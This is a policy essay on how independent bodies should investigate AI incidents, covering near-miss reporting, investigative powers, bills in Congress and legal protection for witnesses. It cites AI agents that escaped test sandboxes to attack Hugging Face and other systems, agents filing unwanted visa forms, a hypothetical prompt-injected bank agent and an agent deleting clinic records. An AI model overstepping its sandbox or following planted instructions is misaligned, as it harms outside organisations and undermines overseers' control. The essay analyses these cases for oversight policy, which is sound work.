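Most laws treat an event as an incident only if it has caused harm. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which draws on nine case studies from safety-critical industries, defines an incident more broadly, as an event that caused harm or could have. GovAI also wants reporting rules to cover near misses, along with incidents in training, evaluation and internal use.

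The Hugging Face case supports them. OpenAI's teams had seen agents overstep in late May and late June, and either event would have been at least a near miss under the federal definition. A report on the first could have reached investigators more than six weeks before the attack, when a few days' work on a sandbox might have fixed the problem. The attack happened during an evaluation, as did Anthropic's hacking incidents and visa applications, so a rule that left out testing would have missed most of what went wrong in 2026.

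But reporting would have helped only if someone at OpenAI had recognised the event as a near miss, and the responders in June saw no need to stop the run. A company that does not think an event was dangerous will not report it unless the rule defines reportable events by observable facts, such as an agent reaching any system outside its sandbox.

The most practical objection is the number of reports. Suppose that one in every 100,000 of the 481 million transcripts that Anthropic searched contained a near miss, an invented rate that may be far too high or too low. The company would have about 4,800 to report, 40 times the number of serious accidents that the American chemical industry reports to the Board in a year. If each took an official ten hours, the work would occupy about 27 people full time for a year. Sidhu and colleagues warn that large numbers of alerts already burden the people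 who have to check them. Investigators who receive too many trivial reports may overlook an important one.

Companies would also have to pay for the sorting, which is a bigger burden for a small developer than for Google. A company that monitors its agents carefully will find more near misses than one that hardly monitors them. If regulators or journalists treat the number of near misses as a measure of danger, they will punish the careful company and give others a reason to stop looking.

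Vague definitions of an incident make both problems worse. Sidhu and colleagues ask where a near miss ends and an incident begins, and whether a recurring failure is one incident or many. About 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face, and Anthropic's agents filed 20 visa forms, so a company could honestly report either case as one incident or many. The terms "significant" and "reasonably foreseeable" are just as vague, so whether a company reported everything or nothing would depend on how cautious its lawyers were.

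Tests raise a further difficulty because developers provoke bad behaviour on purpose. If an evaluation gives a model the chance to deceive its supervisors inside a sealed environment and the model does so, the test has worked. California's exception for such evaluations is sound, but investigators need to hear about behaviour that went beyond the limits of the test or that the test's designers had not expected.

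These objections are good reasons not to require a full report on every near miss, but they don't justify collecting no reports at all. Developers could promptly report each case in which an agent acts on an outside system without permission, and send monthly totals by type for incidents that stayed within their own systems. They should also state how many runs they searched, and how, so that readers can tell whether a high total reflects a dangerous model or thorough monitoring. The boundary between the two categories would still be rough, but so is the chemical rule's $1 million threshold, which companies manage to apply.

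### Severity or learning

Even with good reports, an investigation body the size of the Chemical Safety Board could take on only a handful of cases a year. It could pick those that did the most harm, or those most likely to yield lessons that prevent future harm. Three cases, the first two invented and the third from Anthropic, show where these rules would lead to different choices.

| Incident | Choosing by severity | Choosing by learning |
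|---|---|---|
| Criminals hide instructions in an invoice, and a bank's AI agent sends them $40 million. Two earlier inquiries explained the same trick and how to stop it. | Investigate | Probably decline |
| A hospital's AI tool recommends the wrong dose of a blood thinner, and one patient suffers lasting brain damage. | Investigate | Investigate if other hospitals run the same version |
| A developer's agents submit 20 visa applications to a real government website during tests. Nobody processes them. | Decline | Investigate |

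None of the three would count as a critical safety incident in California.

Severity is easier to apply than instructiveness and harder to manipulate. A company can dispute whether its accident was instructive, but it can't easily dispute a $40 million loss. The public also expects an explanation when people die, and a family told that a death holds no new lessons would have good reason to be angry. But severity depends partly on luck. An agent that sends an unwanted form to a visa office could have sent an unwanted order to a pharmacy instead, and an investigation might find the same causes in both cases. A single measure of severity would also have to compare a brain injury with a bank's loss. The chemical rule avoids this by setting separate thresholds for each kind of harm.

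If investigators chose cases by how much they could learn from them, the visa applications would have ranked near the top. The agents filed forms over several months without anyone stopping them, other developers run similar tests, and the transcripts exist. But investigators have to guess what a case will teach before they have studied it, and staff at HSSIB's predecessor sometimes relied on hunches. The bank's loss looks like a repeat, but someone should ask why the bank had not adopted a protection that two inquiries had recommended. The answer might be more useful than a third explanation of the trick. Discretion also makes it easy to avoid an awkward case, because a body that was nervous of a powerful developer could always say that it expected to learn little.

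Combining the two approaches would work better than using either alone. The law could require the body to investigate every AI incident above a fixed level of harm and let it choose others for what they might teach. The threshold would be high enough to leave most of the staff free for the cases the body chooses. Before declining a case, the body could spend a few days on a preliminary inquiry. In the dosing case, it could learn from one question to the vendor whether the faulty update had gone to one hospital or two hundred.

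## What powers should an AI investigation body have?

Almost all the evidence an AI investigation body needs is on a developer's computers or in the memories of the developer's staff. The outsiders who investigated the incidents of 2026 saw only what OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to show them. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, and other organisations told the Senate that the companies' voluntary commitments to transparency "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to". With legal powers to obtain evidence, investigators could decide what to examine based on what they need to know.

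### Preserving the logs and the model

An order to preserve evidence would stop a developer from deleting anything relevant to an incident. Much of the deletion at an AI company is automatic, so the order has to specify what to keep. It should cover the agents' transcripts with their written reasoning, the logs of every system the agents touched, the alerts from monitoring tools, and staff messages about those alerts. It should also cover the model's weights, because investigators can't rerun the model without them.

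Saving storage space is not a good reason to delete a model's weights. A trillion weights, at two bytes each, take up two terabytes, which fits on one ordinary hard drive. To rerun the model, investigators also need the software that runs it, the settings and system prompt in force at the time, and the key if the developer has encrypted the weights. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI encrypted the research model behind most of the agents, and the investigators could not rerun it. A preservation order could have kept the model equally secure, with an outside custodian holding part of the key so that investigators could use the model under supervision.

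Routine deletion may remove the logs before investigators hear of an incident and order a company to preserve them. The law therefore has to require a company to keep records for a minimum period, and to freeze them as soon as it learns of an incident. European aviation law already requires everyone involved in an accident to preserve documents and recordings without waiting for an order. GovAI similarly wants reporting rules to specify which data developers must keep.

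Keeping records longer increases the risk to customers' privacy, because their logs contain medical questions, business plans and private messages. Test records contain far less such material, and most of the known incidents of 2026 happened in tests. A legislature could require developers to keep test records for years and customers' conversations for a much shorter time.

### Getting inside the company

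The main reason for investigators to enter an AI developer's offices is to search the records directly and question the people who understand them. Investigators enter a refinery to see the wreckage, but an AI developer's offices may not even contain the computers that ran the model, which often belong to a cloud company somewhere else.

METR's investigators could not search OpenAI's records themselves. They waited until their third visit for transcripts that OpenAI then found with one simple search. Investigators with an employee's access, and a legal right to use it, might have run that search on the first evening.

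An investigation body needs a right of access that extends beyond the developer. An outside partner built the evaluations in which Anthropic's models broke into other organisations' systems, so an investigator who could enter only Anthropic's offices could not have checked the partner's account. In the dosing case, the evidence is spread across a hospital, a vendor and the developer of the underlying model.

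Compelled testimony matters most for questions investigators can't answer from transcripts, such as why OpenAI's responders let a test continue in June 2026 after a monitoring tool had raised an alert. Neil Chilson, who heads AI policy at the non-profit Abundance Institute, argued before a House committee on 2 December that existing law can hold people responsible for the year's hacks. *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation* (Johnson, 2026) reports that he traced the hacks to people who "designed the sandboxes, issued the credentials, set the objectives" and supervised the runs. But nobody can judge whether those people took reasonable care without asking them what they knew and decided.

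The Cyber Safety Review Board was a panel in the Department of Homeland Security that reviewed major cyberattacks, and DHS's *A Bill to Establish the Cyber Safety Review Board* (2023) proposed establishing it in law. At a congressional hearing reported by The Washington Times (2024), witnesses disagreed about whether cyber investigators should have subpoena power. Trey Herr of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, favoured it. He argued that companies may have a profit motive to protect information about a complex incident, and that a subpoena "can be a basic and useful mechanism" for getting it.

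If a company resists a subpoena, investigators must wait for a court to enforce it. Transocean held up the Chemical Safety Board for years, partly by disputing whether the statute covered a drilling rig. An AI statute should explicitly cover unreleased models, tests and contractors, and give judges a short deadline for ruling on enforcement. Even then, a subpoena can make an engineer attend and answer questions, but not volunteer something that nobody thought to ask about. Whether engineers volunteer such information depends partly on what courts and employers may later do with it.

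### Running the model and searching its training data

The power to run the model would let investigators repeat an agent's decision under changed conditions. Without it, they can describe what the agent did but can hardly test explanations of why it did it. They would need the exact version of the model, with its safeguards set as they were during the incident, and the agent's environment. To rerun Anthropic's visa applications, for example, they would need both the model and the practice site that failed to load.

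Ortega (2025), in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, proposes giving a government agency extensive "black-box" access to a model (sending it inputs and observing what it does) and some "white-box" access to its internals. Ortega writes that tools for looking inside a model cannot yet reliably explain its output, and so sees internal access mainly as a way to speed up the black-box tests. Under Article 92 of the AI Act, the EU's AI Office can already request access to a general-purpose model to evaluate it, but the Office is a regulator rather than an independent investigator.

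Someone also has to pay for the computing. METR used computing mostly to read OpenAI's records, and ten investigations a year that each used as much would cost more than a quarter of a budget like the Chemical Safety Board's, before investigators reran anything. The statute could require the developer to supply the computing, but it should then also prohibit the developer from slowing the work or monitoring which tests the investigators run.

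Training data is harder to inspect than a transcript, but it is more likely to show where a behaviour came from. OpenAI and Anthropic have both searched their training data for the sources of bad behaviour, but the public has only each company's account of what it found.

Investigators could write a search, run it on the developer's machines and read a sample of the results, without taking the data away. That would be enough to count how often training had rewarded a given behaviour. They would need a stronger power to make a developer retrain a model without some suspect data. Retraining could cost so much that a legislature might reasonably limit this power to the worst incidents, or let the developer refuse if it published its reasons.

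### Publishing without permission

A company under investigation should be able to correct errors and argue for leaving material out of the report, but the investigation body should decide what to publish. Otherwise the public gets the kind of report published in 2026, in which OpenAI and Anthropic decided how much of METR's evidence readers could see. Both companies may have had good reasons, but outsiders can't judge those reasons without seeing what was withheld.

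The Chemical Safety Board's rule is to make information public unless the company can show that disclosure would probably harm it competitively. This is a good starting point for an AI body, which would also need an exception for details that could help someone repeat an attack. The body should state in its report what kind of material it has withheld and why.

The investigation body should also be free to publish findings early, as the Chemical Safety Board did after Texas City. Developers run similar tests, so a company about to start a hacking evaluation needs to know within days that another company's agents escaped their test environment. GovAI notes that the EU's reporting rules do not require developers to routinely share such lessons across the industry.

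### Making recipients answer

The power to require replies to recommendations looks like the weakest of the powers, because a recipient can comply with a letter that refuses everything. After the Washington collision, the FAA sent 33 replies to NTSB recommendations, and in September 2026 the NTSB found 11 of them unacceptable. A private AI company under less scrutiny than a federal regulator may well do worse.

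Without replies, the Board would have had nothing to judge, and neither Congress nor the families of the dead would know which 11 recommendations to ask about. Requiring refusals in writing also makes recipients give their reasons, which are sometimes good. The other 22 replies are less reassuring than they look, because an agency that promises to act may not follow through.

The duty to reply to recommendations should apply to every recipient, as it does in English health care, and not only to federal officials. The EU's aviation regulation gives a recipient 90 days to say what it is doing, or why it is doing nothing, and then gives the investigators 60 days to say whether the reply is adequate. An AI investigation body could publish each recommendation with the reply and its own assessment of that reply.

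Ortega goes further and would legally require all relevant AI providers to carry out the agency's recommendations. The paper's best precedent is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which made two changes that an investigation body without legal force could not have ordered. After a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in 1975, the Commission began research that led to new fire rules in 1980. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, it stationed at least two of its staff at every nuclear plant.

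If the NTSB's recommendations had been binding, the FAA would have had to comply instead of giving 11 unsatisfactory replies. But binding powers would turn investigators into regulators. Investigators would have to estimate the costs of their orders, defend them in court and, after the next incident, investigate whether they had contributed to it. Congress separated the NTSB from the regulator to avoid this conflict. It seems better to let a regulator issue the orders and require it to respond publicly to the investigators' recommendations. In the United States, though, no federal regulator has general authority over the safety of advanced models, so if a developer refused a recommendation, there would often be no one who could order it to comply.

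### What the main proposals would grant

GovAI's brief, published on 18 September 2026, makes seven recommendations. Two would extend reporting to near misses and to events in training, evaluation and internal use. Another would require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. Two more would make it easier to attribute an action to a particular agent and specify the data that developers must preserve. The remaining two would pilot a "safe harbour" for companies that report early and candidly, and require developers to plan repairs, with someone checking that they make the repairs and share the lessons.

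Investigators need attribution because they can't summon a developer until they know whose agent was involved. Hugging Face did not know this when it announced its break-in. GovAI's recommendations, which had not been adopted as of early December, are also practical because they would mostly amend existing reporting rules in American states and the EU, so legislators would not have to design a whole system first.

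In March 2024, Dixon and Frase called for an independent AI incident investigation agency in a paper for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. The agency's board would investigate the root causes of significant incidents and share its findings with developers, policymakers and the public. They also suggest collecting technical data automatically, which would help when nobody realises that an incident is under way. They argue more strongly for having such an agency than for giving it any particular set of powers, and they leave many of the practical details of reporting to later work.

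Ortega's plan is far more detailed. Before releasing a frontier model, a developer would write a "national security case", a structured argument backed by test results that the model does not pose an unacceptable threat. Any event that weakened a claim in that argument would count as an incident, and the developer would have to tell the agency within 24 hours of discovering it. For example, a developer might claim that its model cannot help someone without cybersecurity training attack the electricity grid. If it then found a user getting such help, it would have to report this even if the grid was unharmed. Nuclear operators already report this way. In 2024, one notified the Nuclear Regulatory Commission that a backup containment structure had been out of action for eight hours, although there was no sign of an impending meltdown.

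This definition is clearer than "could plausibly lead to harm", but it gives developers a reason to claim as little as possible. Ortega recognises the problem and suggests that the agency could review each case before release. A bigger weakness is that the plan covers only publicly released models. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on an unreleased model, so the plan would not have covered most of the best-known incident of 2026. The plan was still an academic proposal in late 2026.

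A legislature could borrow much of the legal text for an AI investigation body from aviation, but it would have to add powers to run a model and search its training data, which have no equivalent in air accident investigation. The legal scholar Chatzipanagiotis has argued for independent AI authorities modeled on those in aviation. The preamble to the EU's 2010 regulation on air accidents, as reproduced by Gibraltar Laws, calls for an independent authority to conduct or control each investigation, so that conflicts of interest and outside interference do not affect its findings on causes. It also ties the scope of an investigation to the lessons investigators expect to draw. ICAO's *Model Accident Investigation Authority Act* (2017) is a template that countries can adapt for their own statutes.

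### The bills in Congress

The closest match to an independent investigator in the United States is the Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations, proposed in a bill from Senator Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat. *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks* (Johnson, 2026) described the bill in September. The president would appoint the board's five members to five-year terms, subject to Senate confirmation, and no more than three could belong to one party. The board could subpoena witnesses and would employ engineers, malware analysts and forensic specialists. It would work separately from regulators and would not assign legal fault.

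However, the bill's main trigger for a review covers only hacks by AI agents that affect federal information systems or critical infrastructure. The attack on Hugging Face, a private company, might not qualify. Anthropic's visa applications reached a federal website, but nobody had hacked it. The dosing error would almost certainly not qualify. The bill would partly make up for this by letting the board study near misses, weaknesses in the AI supply chain and gaps in federal oversight.

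In November, members of both parties proposed their own cyber and AI review board (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*). The proposal followed a series of technology outages, so its sponsors may have been concerned about more than rogue agents. Support from both parties should give it a better chance of passing than Markey's bill.

The AI Kill Switch Act would provide some of the evidence an investigator needs, but it would not create an investigation body. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026). The bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a developer to slow, suspend or shut down a model. Companies would also have to report certain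 incidents and preserve forensic records, including the model's weights, according to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI kill switch bill*, from Lieu's office. The OpenAI investigation lacked this power to require preservation, but under the bill the records would serve a department that can also order a shutdown.

Three broader bills on frontier AI have had more attention. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that all three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced models and block dangerous ones. These powers mostly apply before an accident, but each bill would also help investigators in some way.

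Republicans Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin introduced the FRONTIER Act in July, with Democrat Lori Trahan among the first cosponsors. The July text (Office of Rep. Trahan, *The FRONTIER Act*) counts any loss of control of a frontier model, or any unauthorised access to its weights, as a critical safety incident. California's law covers these events only if someone dies or suffers bodily injury, so the Hugging Face attack would have been much more likely to qualify under the July text. Trahan has since issued a revised version, which sets no binding federal safety standards.

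Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get the regulator's approval before releasing an advanced model. A regulator with that power could make approval depend on whether the company had dealt with an earlier recommendation, though the bill's main purpose is licensing.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, require developers to publish and enforce safety frameworks, and penalise violations. Resident evaluators might notice an incident before anyone outside the company, and they would know whom to interview. But they would also be witnesses, and their own oversight might have failed, so someone else would have to lead the investigation. Most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start. None of these bills had become law by early December 2026.

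The following table matches each power with the AI proposals that come closest to it and with bodies that already hold something similar.

| Power | Closest AI proposals | Where something similar exists |
|---|---|---|
| Preserve logs and weights | GovAI: data specified in advance. AI Kill Switch Act: forensic records, including weights | EU air accident law |
| Enter premises and reach staff | SAFE AI draft: government evaluators inside companies | Chemical Safety Board, HSSIB |
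| Run the model | Ortega: black-box and some white-box access | EU AI Office, as a regulator |
| Inspect training data | METR's framework: search by AI classifier | No close equivalent |
| Compel testimony | Markey's bill: subpoenas | Chemical Safety Board, HSSIB |
| Publish without consent | Dixon and Frase: findings that inform the public | Chemical Safety Board, NTSB |
| Make recipients answer | GovAI: repair plans with follow-up. Ortega: compulsory changes | HSSIB, EU air accident law |

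### Are existing laws enough?

At the December hearing, Representative Eric Burlison, a Missouri Republican, wanted to know where existing laws fall short before Congress wrote new ones. He mentioned the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and the laws against fraud and theft. Chilson suggested that the Federal Trade Commission could act against deceptive practices.

Johnson points out that the computer fraud statute requires specific intent to enter a computer without permission, and in many of the reported cases no person had asked the agent to break in. Congress could change the intent rule, and Senator Josh Hawley has suggested making developers criminally liable for hacks by their agents. Either change would make prosecution easier, but it would also give staff more reason to stay silent, and other developers would not learn from a conviction how to build a safer test.

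Burlison also objected that a rule can take two or three years to write, and that the technology will look entirely different by then. This is a strong argument against writing technical standards into statute, but a much weaker one against letting an investigator demand records and question staff, because those powers don't depend on how the next model works.

### Trade secrets, stolen weights and national security

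Transcripts can reveal how a developer trains its models, and a developer's scoring methods could save a competitor months of work. Separate rules for what investigators may see and what they may publish would protect these secrets. Chemical companies have secret processes too, and the Chemical Safety Board still gets access. An AI body would also need penalties for leaks and a waiting period before its staff could join a competitor of a company they had investigated.

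Model weights need stricter treatment because a thief who copies them gets the whole product. A public body with 50 staff would be an attractive target for a foreign intelligence service if it held weights, so it shouldn't hold them. Its investigators could instead run the model on the developer's secure systems.

Investigators would have to be sure that the developer had given them the right model. When the preservation order takes effect, the developer could send them a fingerprint of the model's weights, which is a short code calculated from the whole file that changes if even one number in the file does. Investigators could check the fingerprint again before each session. Somebody independent should watch the developer compute it, because later checks would not show whether the developer had used the right file.

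National security is a harder problem because the same hacking skill can be a commercial feature and a military secret. A release published by Capitol Releases describes a bill on AI incident reporting that would protect classified and security-relevant information and let agencies share reports with the intelligence services and police. Such protections are necessary, but officials could use them to hide embarrassing facts. The Washington collision is an encouraging precedent because a civilian board published its findings even though an Army helicopter was involved. An AI body could employ investigators with security clearances and put secret material in an annex, but someone other than the agency under investigation would need to have the final say on what is secret.

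### Borders, open models and small firms

An AI agent can cause harm in a country where its developer has no staff. The breach of Australia's Medicare statistics portal happened in June 2026, and Johnson reports that OpenAI learned of it only in August. Even if Australia had had an AI investigation body, its investigators could not have entered an office in San Francisco.

Aviation handles cross-border investigations by treaty. Under Annex 13, the country where an aircraft crashes normally leads the investigation, and the countries that designed, built and registered the aircraft may each send a representative. Those representatives bring evidence and expertise that the country of the crash may lack. AI has no such treaty, and negotiating one could take many years. In the meantime, investigation bodies could agree to collect evidence for one another, but this would work only if the developer's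 home country had a body with its own investigative powers. Whether Congress creates a body with such powers therefore matters to the many countries whose hospitals and ministries use American models.

Investigators wouldn't need a preservation order or the developer's permission to test an openly released model, because anyone can download the weights and run them. But the logs are on the user's machine, and investigators may never learn who that user was. Ortega leaves these models to later research, while suggesting that whoever hosts one could be responsible for reporting incidents.

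*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) examined 20 ways of monitoring, checking or restricting AI models while people use them. The technical basis for 15 of them was already in commercial use. But they work only when the company running the model cooperates and the user is not especially skilled. Someone who trains an open model further can remove the controls built into it, although controls on an outside platform may survive. An investigation body would therefore have to work from the records of the victim and of the companies that supplied computing or internet access. It could still question the original developer about the model's training and pre-release tests. In some cases it would have to publish a report on how the harm happened without knowing who started the agent.

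Small firms worry about rules written for companies with thousands of staff, and several of the bills include provisions meant to spare them. The FRONTIER Act's duties vary with the size of the developer, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Under the July text, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, any developer that trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations would have to report incidents. Only those with at least $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI development spending over three years would also need a yearly independent audit. The AI Kill Switch Act also has revenue and computing thresholds, with penalties of up to $20 million a day, according to Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *OpenAI Cyber Incident Fuels Capitol Hill Action* (2026).

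Scaling requirements to the size of a firm or its models makes sense for those that always apply, such as audits and long retention of logs. It makes less sense for investigations, which affect only firms that have had a serious incident. The vendor of the hospital's dosing tool might have 20 employees and never have trained a large model, but its software update left a patient with brain damage. An investigation body should be able to demand the vendor's records, as it could any other firm's. It could limit the burden by requesting only what the case requires and paying for the computing.

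## Should evidence given to investigators be kept out of court?

An engineer who admits a mistake to investigators also creates evidence for anyone who wants to sue, prosecute or dismiss that engineer. England therefore gives its hospital investigators a "safe space", a legal rule that keeps what people tell them from courts, employers and regulators, with exceptions. The argument for such a rule has four steps:

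1. Investigators need people to talk candidly about what they did and why.
2. People who fear blame are less candid.
3. A legal promise of confidentiality makes them more candid.
4. What everyone learns as a result is worth more than what courts and families lose.

The evidence gets thinner with each step.

### Does protection make people talk?

Texas City shows why investigators need witnesses to be candid. Nobody had logged the telephone instruction that led an operator to keep the valve closed, so investigators could learn of it only by asking people. Similarly, an AI agent's transcript can't show why a member of staff closed an alert.

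There is reasonable evidence of fear among hospital staff. Nearly two-fifths of NHS staff do not feel safe to speak up about concerns, according to survey results cited in Patient Safety Learning's *The King's Speech 2026* (2026), though raising a concern at work is not the same as answering an investigator's questions. Rosie Benneyworth, HSSIB's interim chief executive, gave MPs a more telling example in TheyWorkForYou's *Examination of Witness* (2026). National guidance advises against using risk-assessment tools for self-harm, yet HSSIB found staff on mental health wards using them everywhere, partly because software would not let them past the first screen until they ticked a box, and partly because they were afraid a coroner would ask them about the tools.

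Staff may fear their managers more than the courts. Peter Walsh, then head of the patient charity Action against Medical Accidents, told the Joint Committee on the Draft Health Service Safety Investigations Bill (2018) that he had asked more than 1,000 health professionals what worried them about investigations. The main answer was their employers. The poll was informal and Walsh opposed the safe space, but Scott Morrish, who supported it after the avoidable death of his son Sam, also thought that staff mostly feared regulators, weak leaders and colleagues. If they are right, a rule that only keeps evidence out of damages suits does little to reduce staff's main fear.

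It is much harder to show that legal protection makes people more candid. One investigator said that hospital staff relaxed when they learned that HSSIB's predecessor was not a regulator. This was before the statutory safe space began in October 2023, so the statute can't have been what put them at ease. Benneyworth told MPs there was "no doubt" that the safe space improves safety, and cited a century of air accident investigation. Walsh attributed aviation's record more to an industry culture that doesn't punish people for taking part. Aviation has both the culture and the legal protection, so its safety record can't settle the disagreement.

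A comparison of what staff told investigators before and after October 2023 would be better evidence. The health secretary must review HSSIB's effectiveness by the end of September 2027, and that review would be a good time to make the comparison.

HSSIB can rarely show how many patients a recommendation saved, and nobody seems to have counted the families who lost a court case because they could not use something a nurse told investigators. How much families lose depends on exactly what the law withholds.

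### Three legal designs

The American rules are narrow. No part of the Chemical Safety Board's conclusions, findings or recommendations may be used in a suit for damages over the accident, but anyone suing can still prove the same facts with company records and witnesses.

*Testimony by Employees in Legal Proceedings* (eCFR, 2001) extends the bar to the Board's staff. They may testify about facts they observed first-hand, if the information is not reasonably available elsewhere, but may not give opinions. In civil cases they may testify only once per investigation, after the Board has issued its report, and only in writing or in a deposition (sworn questioning outside court). The regulation's stated aims are to save staff time and public money, keep the Board out of controversies unrelated to its work, preserve its impartiality and prevent lawyers from extracting opinions. These aims do not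 include encouraging witnesses to be candid, so the American rule is weak support for the claim that investigators need secrecy.

The NTSB, on which Congress modelled the Chemical Safety Board, has a similar rule. Its report on an accident cannot be used as evidence in civil suits for damages, but its investigators' factual reports can.

England's rule is far broader. Under the *Health and Care Act 2022*, "protected material" is any information, document or item that HSSIB holds for its investigations, that relates to a safety incident, and that is not already lawfully public. Current and former HSSIB staff may not disclose it. Anyone who knowingly or recklessly does so, and knows or suspects that the law forbids it, commits a crime punishable by a fine. People who receive a draft report can commit a similar offence by passing on protected material. Other public bodies cannot use their own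 legal powers to demand or seize the material.

| | Chemical Safety Board | NTSB | HSSIB |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the rule covers | Conclusions, findings and recommendations | The Board's accident report | Reports, and all protected material |
| Where it applies | Suits for damages | Civil suits for damages | Reports: civil, criminal, employment and professional disciplinary cases. Protected material: disclosure to anyone |
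| Can litigants prove the same facts? | Yes | Yes | Yes, with evidence from the hospital or witnesses, not from HSSIB |
| Can a court make an exception? | The rule contains none | The rule contains none | Yes, the High Court |

HSSIB may disclose protected material in a few situations. If there is a serious and continuing risk to a patient or the public, the chief investigator may tell someone who can deal with it, but only what that person needs to know. HSSIB may also publish protected material in a report if it decides that the benefit to patients outweighs the risk of deterring future witnesses.

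Anyone else who wants the evidence has to apply to the High Court. Schedule 14 of the *Health and Care Act 2022* lets the court order disclosure only if the interests of justice outweigh two harms: deterring people from giving information to investigators, and hindering improvements in the safety of care. HSSIB can argue against the application.

Courts sometimes see a strong need for evidence given to investigators. The law firm Clyde & Co (2023) described a case with disputed facts in which a court ordered the disclosure of evidence that midwives had given to maternity investigators. These investigators are separate from HSSIB, whose statutory protection covers only what HSSIB holds.

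### What families, coroners and the ombudsman wanted

Walsh and Morrish disagreed most sharply about how the safe space would affect families. Walsh told the committee that an expert group advising on the new body had wanted families to receive all relevant information about the patient's treatment and be free to use it. He argued that the draft bill did the reverse and would push families to find "the best lawyer you've got" before an investigation began. Morrish hoped that the safe space would bring out information people were withholding out of fear, and that families would benefit when it appeared in the final report. He had spent more than five years in the complaints system and would have welcomed a safe space to speak himself, because he didn't want to hurt staff who had tried to help his son.

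Morrish believed only witness statements would be protected, while Walsh read the bill as covering any information. The Act Parliament passed protects almost everything HSSIB holds. An amendment listed by Parallel Parliament (2021) would have let the chief investigator disclose findings to patients involved in an incident, but the Act contains no such exception. Hodge Jones & Allen, a law firm that represents claimants, complains in *The Healthcare Safety Investigation Branch (HSIB)* of a "cloak of secrecy" that shuts out even the patient. Families do get the published report, and HSSIB must involve them in its investigations as far as practicable.

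The 2021 bill would have let senior coroners, who hold inquests into unexplained deaths, demand protected material, but this provision did not become law. The argument for it was that coroners have a duty to investigate the facts fully and expose them to public scrutiny, and a nurse's account may be the best evidence of how someone died.

Parallel Parliament's *Health and Care Bill Debate* (2022) includes the case against giving coroners access to this evidence. The peer who moved to delete the provisions on HSSIB argued that a coroner who received relevant material would in practice have to disclose it at the inquest. Relatives' lawyers could then question the witness about it, and the inquest could end in a finding of unlawful killing, so in the peer's view no doctor would regard the arrangement as a safe space. The peer also doubted that coroners needed this access, since they had managed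 for decades without similar access to the health ombudsman's files.

The Medical Defence Union, which defends doctors in legal cases, had lobbied for the change, according to MDU Journal's *Safe spaces and the Health Services Safety Investigations Body*. The House of Lords backed a narrower amendment from Lord Hunt that removed only the coroners' power, and the government accepted it on 30 March 2022, according to Parallel Parliament. Coroners who want protected material must now persuade the High Court to release it, as anyone else must.

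The ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the NHS, also failed to get access to HSSIB's protected evidence. In PHSO's *Health and Care Bill* (2022), the ombudsman's office objected that the bill would restrict its access to evidence for the first time in 55 years. Staff might give one account to HSSIB and another to the ombudsman, who could reconcile them only by going to court. The office already investigated in private and proposed to join the safe space, keeping HSSIB's material secret unless the High Court allowed disclosure. The Venice Commission, which advises European governments on constitutional law, supported the ombudsman, partly because the bill was going to give coroners access. Parliament removed that inconsistency by denying coroners access as well.

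This seems too strict on the ombudsman, who could have checked HSSIB's own conduct without making witnesses' statements public. Excluding coroners is easier to defend, because an inquest is a public hearing.

Parliament was right to refuse the government's proposal to extend the safe space to hospitals investigating themselves or each other. AvMA's *"Wholly misconceived" safe space proposals rejected by Joint Select Committee* reports that the joint committee called the idea "wholly misconceived", and UK Parliament's *Joint Committee on Health Service Safety Investigations Bill publishes report* (2018) cites the likely conflict of interest. The government agreed to drop the proposal, according to the law firm Browne Jacobson (2019). An AI developer investigating its own incident would have the same conflict, so its internal review should get no special protection.

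### Just culture

Many safety-critical industries use "just culture" to decide what should happen to someone who behaved badly, which confidentiality rules don't settle. Under this approach, employers don't punish honest errors. If someone has drifted into a risky shortcut, the employer corrects them and finds out why the shortcut became normal. Employers discipline people who knew they were taking a serious and unjustified risk. A common test is whether a colleague with the same training would probably have done the same thing in the same situation.

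CircleID's *Safe for Whom* describes a pilot who made a clearly honest error. An air traffic controller told the pilot to stay out of a block of controlled airspace, but another radio call drowned out the words that distinguished "you are cleared" from "remain clear". The pilot flew through a corner of it and reported the mistake to a confidential system run by NASA. According to TinyFish's *What the evidence list actually defines*, the FAA waives fines for inadvertent violations reported to this system within 10 days, but not for accidents, crimes, deliberate violations or repeat offenders. The FAA would not have waived a fine if the pilot had heard "remain clear" and flown in anyway.

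Most cases are harder to classify, and hindsight makes an error look more reckless than it was. Safety investigators should let others decide whether someone was reckless, because people will not speak freely to an investigator who may make that judgment. HSSIB's investigations do not stop the police or a regulator from gathering their own evidence.

### The engineer and the deadline

A hypothetical case shows how protecting staff differs from protecting a company. A developer plans to release an AI agent on Tuesday and has told staff to finish testing by Monday. On Friday night, a monitoring tool alerts the engineer on duty that the agent has connected to an outside system. She closes the alert without investigating. Over the weekend, the agent deletes a dialysis clinic's appointments, and a patient who misses treatment dies. The family sues the developer.

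The engineer tells investigators that she suspected the alert was real, but a director had warned her team that anyone who stopped the test would have to explain it to the chief executive. Neither her suspicion nor the warning appears in any record. The investigators conclude that the deadline contributed to the death.

Under all three designs, the family's lawyers could require the developer to hand over the alert log, the transcript and the email setting the deadline. They could also question the engineer and the director under oath. Both American rules would bar them from using the investigators' conclusion about the deadline in their damages suit, while the English rule would let them use it only with the High Court's permission.

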